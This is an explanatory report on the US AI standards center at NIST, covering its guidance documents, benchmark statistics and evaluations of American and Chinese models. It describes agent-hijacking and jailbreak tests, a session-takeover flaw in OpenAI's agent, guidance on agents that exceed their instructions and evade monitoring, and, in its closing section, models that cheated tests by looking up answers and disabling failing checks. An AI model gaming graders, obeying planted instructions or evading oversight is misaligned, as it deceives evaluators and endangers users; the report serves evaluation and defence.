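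The United States remains a member, and NIST announced the first document in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The announcement is good evidence that the center supported the text, but not that it led the work. It is unconfirmed whether American staff attended the Seoul meeting. The United States set up the network and was the host in November 2024, so its role now looks smaller than it was then.

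The network's emphasis on measurement probably made it easier for the center to stay despite its duty to resist foreign regulation, because a joint document on how to score a test does not commit anyone to a law.

The network gives the center better methods and possibly results it can compare with those of other countries. There is no sign that members use it to lend one another staff or computing power, so it adds little direct capacity to test a new model.

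The direct relationship with UK AISI is more valuable. The two institutes worked together in 2024 and 2025 and ran another joint exercise in 2026, when the American body was still called CAISI. NIST lists the exercise between the consortium's relaunch at the end of May and a testbed program that began in July, so it probably took place in early summer. UK AISI has several times the center's budget, and a shared test could save the center more work than it adds.

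### OpenMined and the General Services Administration

In March 2026 the center signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. A developer may not want to hand over its model or its users' data, and the tester may not want to reveal its questions, some of which may be classified or belong to another organization. If both could keep their material hidden and still get a result they trusted, the center might be able to run tests that the parties would otherwise refuse.

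Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, is working on a simpler answer to the same problem. In July it launched a testbed that keeps the test data hidden from the developers whose models it evaluates, but they still have to trust NIST with access to their models.

The center's other new agreement, also from March, is a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. According to NIST, the agreement supports evaluating AI at the purchasing stage for USAi, GSA's service for giving federal agencies access to AI models. An evaluation at that stage could matter more to a developer than voluntary advice, because the developer might lose government customers after a poor result.

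OpenMined's methods could give the center access to more models and data, while the GSA memorandum gives it more work. Agencies buy many AI products and need to know whether each one suits their purposes, which requires different tests from those that check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Unless GSA supplies staff or money, the same small team will have to do both kinds of testing. As of November 2026, neither agreement had a known published result.

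## Technical guidance: drafts kept, dropped and newly written

In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute's main guidance was a draft on how developers should keep people from misusing their models. No final version is known, and CAISI has since written mostly about how to measure AI systems. In October 2026 it returned to advising developers, this time on AI agents that exceed their instructions. All of this guidance is voluntary.

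### What the center writes and what ITL writes

The AI Risk Management Framework sets out how to map, measure, manage and govern AI risks, and a later supplement applies it to generative AI. NIST published the framework in January 2023, ten months before the Biden administration announced the institute, and the framework never depended on the institute.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its future work. An unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reported that no draft had appeared by April. No revised version is known, so the 2023 text is apparently still current.

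NIST's March slides also describe how the agency divides its AI work between CAISI and ITL. CAISI's listed aims are to promote the adoption of American AI, keep it secure, and track competition with China. ITL's are to change how people measure AI's trustworthiness, help organizations decide how to use AI, and strengthen the American position in technical standards.

In practice both write about evaluation. ITL runs ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a program that helps organizations judge the effects of the systems they deploy. In August 2026 NIST announced a draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing everything from statistical models to agents. NIST's cybersecurity program works on attacks against AI, and in November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of these attacks, open for comment until 18 December. The testbed that another NIST division opened in July adds to the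 overlap. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside researchers can contribute questions to the testbed, and NIST will run leading models on them.

The center generally writes about the most advanced general-purpose models, while ITL writes about all kinds of AI. They published NIST AI 800-3 jointly, and Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), which has one author from each, presented the problem when NIST began work on AI incidents in May 2026. If the center closed, NIST would keep its risk framework and general evaluation programs but lose the staff who write guidance based on their experience testing unreleased models.

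### NIST AI 800-1 on misuse

The institute wrote NIST AI 800-1 for developers of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. It covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop a weapon, attack computers or generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It does not cover accidents. The second draft, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), gives developers seven objectives:

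1. **Identify the risks.** Before training a model, forecast its abilities from similar existing models. Then describe who might misuse it, the steps they would have to take and the harm that would follow.
2. **Plan.** Decide which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and allow enough time and staff to build them.
3. **Protect the model.** If theft would be dangerous, secure the weights against outsiders and disloyal employees.
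4. **Measure.** Test the model's abilities, and have a red team try to get around its safeguards.
5. **Reduce the risk before release.** Base the decision to deploy on evidence that the safeguards work.
6. **Monitor.** Look for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. **Disclose.** Share how the organization manages these risks.

Under each objective, the institute listed practices, recommendations for carrying them out and records that could show whether a developer had done so. The advice on measurement is the most specific. A developer can start with cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model and, when interpreting the results, allow for any extra time or money a real attacker would have.

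Some of the recommendations would be expensive to follow. For example, if a model is safe only as long as nobody steals it, and the developer learns that theft has become more likely, the institute recommends adjusting or halting further development until the developer has dealt with the problem.

### What changed between the two drafts

The most important change concerned risk thresholds. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024), asked each developer to decide how much misuse risk it considered unacceptable and to set a threshold for every threat it had identified. In January 2025 the institute replaced this with a recommendation to match safeguards to a model's expected abilities, though it still asked developers to consider their tolerance for risk and explain why their safeguards were adequate. A list of safeguards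 is much harder for outsiders to check than a published threshold, which they can compare with a test result to see whether the company crossed it.

The January draft also limits its scope to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do without it. For example, a model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little risk, even if the chemistry is dangerous. In July, the institute had recommended that developers consider what other tools an attacker has, but it had not made this comparison part of the scope.

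A new section of the document assigns roles to eight groups besides the original developers, including cloud companies, platforms that host models, app stores and independent evaluators. New appendices explain how to design measurements and how to apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks.

Outside comments influenced at least some of the guidance. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the guidance for other companies in the supply chain in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) and said several changes matched its earlier suggestions.

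### An unfinished draft

The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. Public sources show no announcement of a final version or a withdrawal. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists the document as a second draft, but that web page was last updated two days after the release. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that the guide was still an active project as of August 2025. This is weak evidence because no new draft followed.

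NIST's slides from March 2026 are better evidence. They list the center's evaluation guidelines as 800-2, 800-3, 800-4 and two documents still to come, but omit 800-1. The center had probably stopped working on 800-1 by then.

The change of administration did not force the center to stop work on 800-1, though it is the obvious explanation. The institute had cited Biden's AI order as one basis for the guidance, and Trump revoked that order within days of the draft's release. But the institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in effect. The appendices of 800-1 cover cyber, biological and chemical misuse, the same three dangers NIST names in the center's current mission, so the center could have revised the draft and published it under its new name.

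| Document or program | Start | Status in early December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Published January 2023 | In use; revision planned | Managing the risks of any AI system |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | No known final version or withdrawal | Preventing misuse of powerful models |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of 30 January 2026 | No known final version | Running automated benchmark tests |
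| AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February 2026 | No known standard so far | Security and compatibility of AI agents |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published 19 February 2026 | Final | Statistics for benchmark results |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Workshops in spring 2025; published March 2026 | Final | Problems in monitoring AI after deployment |
| Incident practices | Published 16 October 2026 | Version 1.0 | Agents that exceed their instructions in training or testing |
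| Draft on evaluating uplift | 24 November 2026 | Released for comment | Measuring how much AI helps people |

### NIST AI 800-2: running a benchmark

The draft of 800-2 deals with automated benchmarks, in which another model often grades the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it divides the work into three stages:

- choosing what to measure and which benchmark to use;
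- setting up and running the test;
- analyzing and reporting the results.

Mistakes at any stage can make a score misleading. A quiz about toxic chemicals measures knowledge, for example, and a high score does not show that the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. A model may also do much better when the tester lets it use software tools or try several times. If the tester reports only a percentage, nobody else can repeat the test or compare its result with another.

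The center wrote the draft for technical staff at developers, organizations that use AI and independent evaluators. It drew partly on its own work with leading American developers, so its tests, though largely unpublished, have contributed to public guidance. It acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot answer every question about a model, but said they are useful to testers who lack time, expertise or money, limits that the center largely shares.

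Comments on 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) approved of the three stages and pointed to its researchers' own work on agent reliability. An agent that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt, and a single average score can hide this. The civil rights groups' *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the attempt to make evaluations valid and reproducible and asked NIST to expand it. The center did not plan to publish the comments it received.

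In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) linked to the January text of the draft in its guidance on automated evaluations. This suggests that the center had not yet finished a newer version.

### NIST AI 800-3: how certain is a score?

The center and ITL distinguish between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. The same score can estimate both, but the uncertainty differs.

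Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half right only 10% of the time, so its average score over many attempts is 50%. There are two sources of uncertainty:

- **The model is inconsistent.** For each question, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- **The questions differ in difficulty.** The chance of a right answer is always 0.4 above or below the average of 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.4² = 0.16.

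If the tester cares only about these 100 questions, their difficulty adds no error, because the tester has asked all of them. With *k* attempts at each question, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is √(0.09 / (100*k*)). If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, a different sample could have been easier or harder, so the standard error rises to √((0.16 + 0.09/*k*) / 100).

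| Attempts at each question | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 points |

More attempts at each question reduce the uncertainty that comes from inconsistent answers, but they cannot show how the model would do on questions outside the test. Adding questions reduces that remaining uncertainty. With 400 questions instead of 100, the 4.0 points in the last row would fall to 2.0.

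The distinction can change whether one model appears clearly better than another. Suppose that a second, equally consistent model scores about 55% and that both models try each question ten times. For the 100 questions alone, the 95% confidence intervals are about 48–52% and 53–57%, so the second model is clearly better on this benchmark. For all similar questions, the intervals are about 42–58% and 47–63%, which overlap widely. A careful tester would then compare the models question by question, since both answered the same ones, and might still find a real difference.

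Evaluators commonly calculate a score's uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, with one attempt per question, it would give 5.0 points, although the correct figure for the fixed set of questions is 3.0.

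The center and ITL also applied a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, to the results of 22 leading language models on three well-known benchmarks. The method, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, uses all the results together to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gave similar scores to simple averaging and narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

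The difficulty estimates can reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was particularly difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels did not predict well which questions were hard for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or some of the labels are wrong.

The method can also distinguish between tasks with similar average scores. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more between questions, so a user could hope to learn which table problems to avoid. On the logic task, a model that answered a question correctly once was less likely to do so again.

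Generalized accuracy depends on the assumption that the questions resemble a random sample. Benchmark writers often choose questions deliberately, for instance to include only hard ones, and standard errors do not correct for that. The center and ITL ask evaluators to decide which kind of accuracy they mean and to state their assumptions, but do not prescribe one formula for every test. Following this advice would improve many published comparisons.

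### NIST AI 800-4: monitoring after release

The center studied how organizations monitor AI systems already in use, because tests before release take place under controlled conditions and some models can detect when they are being tested. It held three workshops in April and May 2025, the last with the consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

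Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, arrived at six kinds of monitoring. They ask:

- whether the system still works as intended;
- whether the service runs reliably;
- how people interact with it;
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse;
- whether it complies with laws and other rules;
- whether its wider effects are good for people.

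They also recorded obstacles to monitoring. For example, companies share too little information about incidents and struggle to expand human checks as fast as they release products. Methods for detecting deceptive behavior are still immature. The team left open basic questions such as who should monitor a system and how often.

The paper lists problems but offers little help to a company that has to set up monitoring soon. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance. The method shows which problems experts mention, but not how common or serious they are.

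The project also clearly carried over from the institute to CAISI. The workshops took place before Lutnick recast the institute in June 2025, and CAISI published the result nine months later. But four of the eight authors had left NIST by then.

### Standards for AI agents

The center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the same unsigned guide that reported on the risk framework. The initiative supports research, guidelines, industry-led standards and work with outside organizations. NIST says the initiative aims for agents that people adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with one another's systems.

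The center had already asked the public in January how to secure agents, and received about 400 submissions. It asked which threats are unique to agents, where ordinary cybersecurity falls short, and how to limit and monitor an agent's access. ITL contributed a paper on identity and authorization, or how a computer system can determine which agent is acting and what the agent's user has allowed it to do.

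In March NIST said that two sets of guidelines were coming, one on agent security and one to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Neither is known to have appeared.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

On 16 October 2026, the center, together with the NSA and CISA, published its most direct advice to developers since 800-1. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

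The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. An unauthorized payment by an agent could be one. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

The ten practices run from preparing for an incident to reporting it, according to National Law Review. Before a run, a developer should give the agent as little access as possible and assume that it will often find mistakes in the controls. During the run, the developer should monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and keep the monitoring system out of the agent's reach. After an incident, the developer should stop the agent, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence.

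The developer should restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. If the incident happened during training, the developer also has to avoid teaching the model to hide such behavior better. After making any legally required reports, the developer can voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with the center and the NSA.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of Mitiga objected that the practices neglect the organizations that agents break into. By his account, about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services, but his objection is partly right, because the agencies tell developers to notify affected parties and share evidence with them but give those parties little advice.

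AI guidance may also come from elsewhere in NIST. MeriTalk reported that the agency plans to update its general incident response guide and may add a section on AI misuse and malfunction.

### Advice to developers or methods for everyone

The center arguably lost something important with 800-1, because measuring a model does not show a developer what to do about a bad result. With 800-2 and 800-3, an evaluator can test a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry and state the uncertainty correctly. It was 800-1 that addressed whether the developer should then delay the release, add safeguards or protect the weights better.

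Even without legal force, a final version of 800-1 could also have given customers and courts a common reference for judging whether a company acted reasonably on misuse. National Law Review expects the October practices to become that kind of benchmark. The loss is limited because the draft remains public and any developer can follow it.

The opposing view is that NIST should establish how to measure a risk before advising on how to manage it. SIIA, a software industry association, made a similar argument in its comments on the first draft, asking the institute to give technical guidance where it could and label other practices "aspirational". The institute acknowledged that few techniques existed for testing safeguards under real conditions. Measurement methods are also useful to people who disagree about which risks matter, so they may survive a change of administration more easily.

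That is a good reason to do the measurement work first, but a weaker reason to leave 800-1 unfinished. NIST has long advised organizations on what to do as well as how to measure, in its AI risk framework and cybersecurity guides. The center still gives such advice in its October practices, which address the danger of an agent acting on its own, but it has no final guidance on people deliberately misusing a model.

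NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift could supply part of what was missing. Developers cannot estimate the marginal risk described in 800-1 without measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. Better methods would make that estimate more reliable, but developers would still have to decide for themselves how much added risk is too much.

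## Model evaluations before and after the recasting

The center still tests advanced AI models, but the public now sees very little of its work on American ones. Its last known report on a pre-deployment evaluation of an American model is from December 2024. Since September 2025 it has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, in enough detail to show that it still uses several of the AI Safety Institute's methods.

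### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institute and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Their technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) compares it with the upgraded Sonnet on the same cyber tests, and also with the earlier Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Each institute ran its own tests, and in most of them the model worked as an agent. The testers gave it a task and software tools, ran each command it wrote on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the result, repeating this until the model finished or ran out of steps.

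The US institute's cyber test was Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Solving one requires finding a hidden string of text, the "flag", by breaking into a system or analyzing a file. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, and the main score was the share it solved at least once.

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 Cybench challenges | 45% | 35% |
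| UK: cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks for an apprentice | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Sonnet had the best or joint best reference score in all three cyber rows. The UK apprentice score for o1 is uncertain because the technical report gives 46% in its summary and 36% in its results. The shorter web version, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%.

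The two institutes concluded that o1 was roughly level with existing models, except in cryptography. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that any other model solved, while the upgraded Sonnet solved 14. o1 was the only model to solve three of the challenges, all in cryptography. But if o1 and Sonnet were equally good, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that the same model solved all four challenges on which they differed. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

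The US institute tested o1 in biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra tools, it did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables in research papers. Access to bioinformatics software improved its answers, mainly on DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

Specialists from the NSA and CISA read the cyber test records and judged how realistic the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security contributed expertise in biology.

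The institutes said they had o1 only for a short time and had to adapt their software to the early version, which had trouble using tools. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe to release, or as a reliable ranking of the models. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results, so the government's report was the main public record of them.

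### Agent hijacking from 2025 to 2026

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants commands in material that an AI agent reads. The attack works because the agent usually receives that material and its user's instructions as one block of text. The institute published its experiments on hijacking on 17 January 2025, and NIST now credits them to CAISI, the institute's later name, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

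The testers started with AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messages and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data. The institute fixed errors in the framework and added more dangerous attacks, in which the agent ran a program from an untrusted address, sent a user's files to a stranger, or emailed phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet that day.

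The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks well. The institute and red teamers from UK AISI then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and tested them on another, to check that they also worked on unfamiliar tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

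Repeated attempts also helped the attacker, raising the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some of the attacks consistently. The institute therefore recommended reporting each task separately. An attack that rarely works may still matter a lot if it steals all of a user's files.

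CAISI used hijacking tests in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. It also built a private benchmark, HijackEval, which appears in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Part of the method | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | AgentDojo's four simulated settings | The center's own simulated email, calendar and documents |
| Known attacks | AgentDojo's standard attacks | The best of 31 public attacks for each model |
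| Attacks written for the model | By human red teamers, with UK AISI | By an automated system |
| Separate tasks for developing and measuring attacks | Yes | Yes, for the public attacks |
| Repetition | 25 attempts at each attack | A long series of new attacks, in five separate runs |

The center kept the main ideas and automated the most laborious step, finding each model's weaknesses. GLM-5.2 withstood all the public attacks. It also resisted the automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though less well than the closed-weight American models.

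The center also still uses human attackers. In early 2026 it helped analyze a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true, so an attacker could benefit from practicing on the most resistant model. The center will receive the competition's data for its own tests.

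### Security flaws in OpenAI's agent

In 2025 CAISI also tested finished products. OpenAI said this expanded their work together, which had until then focused on what OpenAI's models could do.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have got past the agent's safeguards, taken control of its session and impersonated the user on other websites. A trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

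The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness in the AI model. A tester who only asked the model questions would have missed it, and a conventional security team that knew little about hijacking might have too. UK AISI worked instead on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

This is the best public example of the center's testing leading to a specific fix. It also shows that CAISI could still do such work three months after the recasting. CAISI found flaws in Anthropic's systems as well.

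### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 in 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models. It compared three models from DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Its main findings, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, were these:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1.
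- One American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those on the leading American models.
- That DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8%.
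- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In December CAISI followed with a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The report also includes scores for several models from the DeepSeek evaluation.

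| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
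| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

### Were the DeepSeek comparisons fair?

Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", but the table supports a narrower claim. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by a wide margin in cyber, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of them and gpt-oss on six. Gpt-oss is the American model in the table with published weights, so it is the most relevant comparison for a company that wants to run a model on its own computers.

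The evaluation was also one version behind when it came out. Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that CAISI had left out V3.2, which DeepSeek released in the same week as the report. This is hardly a fault, since testing takes time.

The cost figure attracted attention because DeepSeek was known for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini. CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the method's limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Matching models by performance is reasonable because a buyer cares about the price of a finished task, but the result depends heavily on which model the tester picks.

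The security comparison has a less obvious weakness. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights itself instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. TechRepublic says CAISI tested all the models this way, but that cannot be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret.

CAISI's later GLM-5.2 assessment explains the setup more fully. In its security tests, the American models ran with the filters their developers add to the public versions, while the Chinese models ran without any. The results show what a company can expect if it hosts a Chinese model without adding protection, but not how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

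The administration chose the political framing. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the term "adversary AI". Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Nine months earlier, the institute had warned readers not to use its scores to rank models.

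Such framing does not make the measurements wrong, and the center's next report on DeepSeek is fairly good evidence that its staff did not adjust their results to suit the Secretary.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It found the model more cost-efficient than its closest American rival, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

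This time CAISI explained its choice of American model for comparison in the published text. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost much more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It also committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. However, it compared costs only on tasks both models solved, which left out money spent on failed attempts.

The main finding was that V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the leading American models. To get from test scores to months, CAISI used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is:

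*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro gives it 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

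CAISI then estimated how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

Private tests explain part of the difference. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro was only 5 points behind Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, it was 16 points behind. Models may have learned the public questions, but not PortBench's. But nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for errors.

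The gap also varies widely by subject, which a single figure in months doesn't show. V4 Pro was at most 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics but 39 points behind on a cyber benchmark. CAISI ran only some of that benchmark's tasks and estimated V4 Pro's full score from them.

### GLM-5.2 and access to American models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's assessment of the model is dated 8 July, but NIST released it on 17 July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model with published weights at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

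| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model has to turn each into as powerful an attack as it can. The mathematics scores are so close to 100 that they no longer distinguish the best models.

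CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for similar work without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These tests measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, and a person who has the weights can remove the refusals.

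The assessment also indicates that Anthropic and OpenAI were still giving the center special access to their models in mid-2026. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public cannot get, with their outer safeguards switched off. The models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them, so CAISI may still have underestimated what they can do.

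The evaluation also required considerable computing skill. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented processors and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's own results. Small choices affected the scores. For example, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

### Catching models that cheat

An AI model can sometimes get a high score without doing the intended task. In late 2025 CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the records of its past tests for cheating, and staff checked each successful case it found. Models cheated in two main ways.

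Models sometimes looked up an answer instead of working it out. On Cybench, GPT-5 found solutions on the internet three times and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix old software errors, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the program that already contained the fix.

A model could also satisfy the automatic grader without solving the problem. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but it flooded the server with random data instead. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that would not have worked as real repairs, such as disabling a check that kept failing.

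Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. The center had also mistakenly left a Cybench answer in a file that the models could open.

The center caught only American models succeeding in these ways, which may have inflated their lead over DeepSeek's. On Cybench the effect is too small to change the result. Even if GPT-5 had tried each of the 40 challenges only once, three dishonest solutions would account for 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over V3.1. The CVE-Bench gap is less certain because the center's version has only 15 tasks, each worth nearly 7 points, and Opus 4 was among the models that got around the intended flaw. The center may have used different test runs in the two reports, so this is only a rough check.

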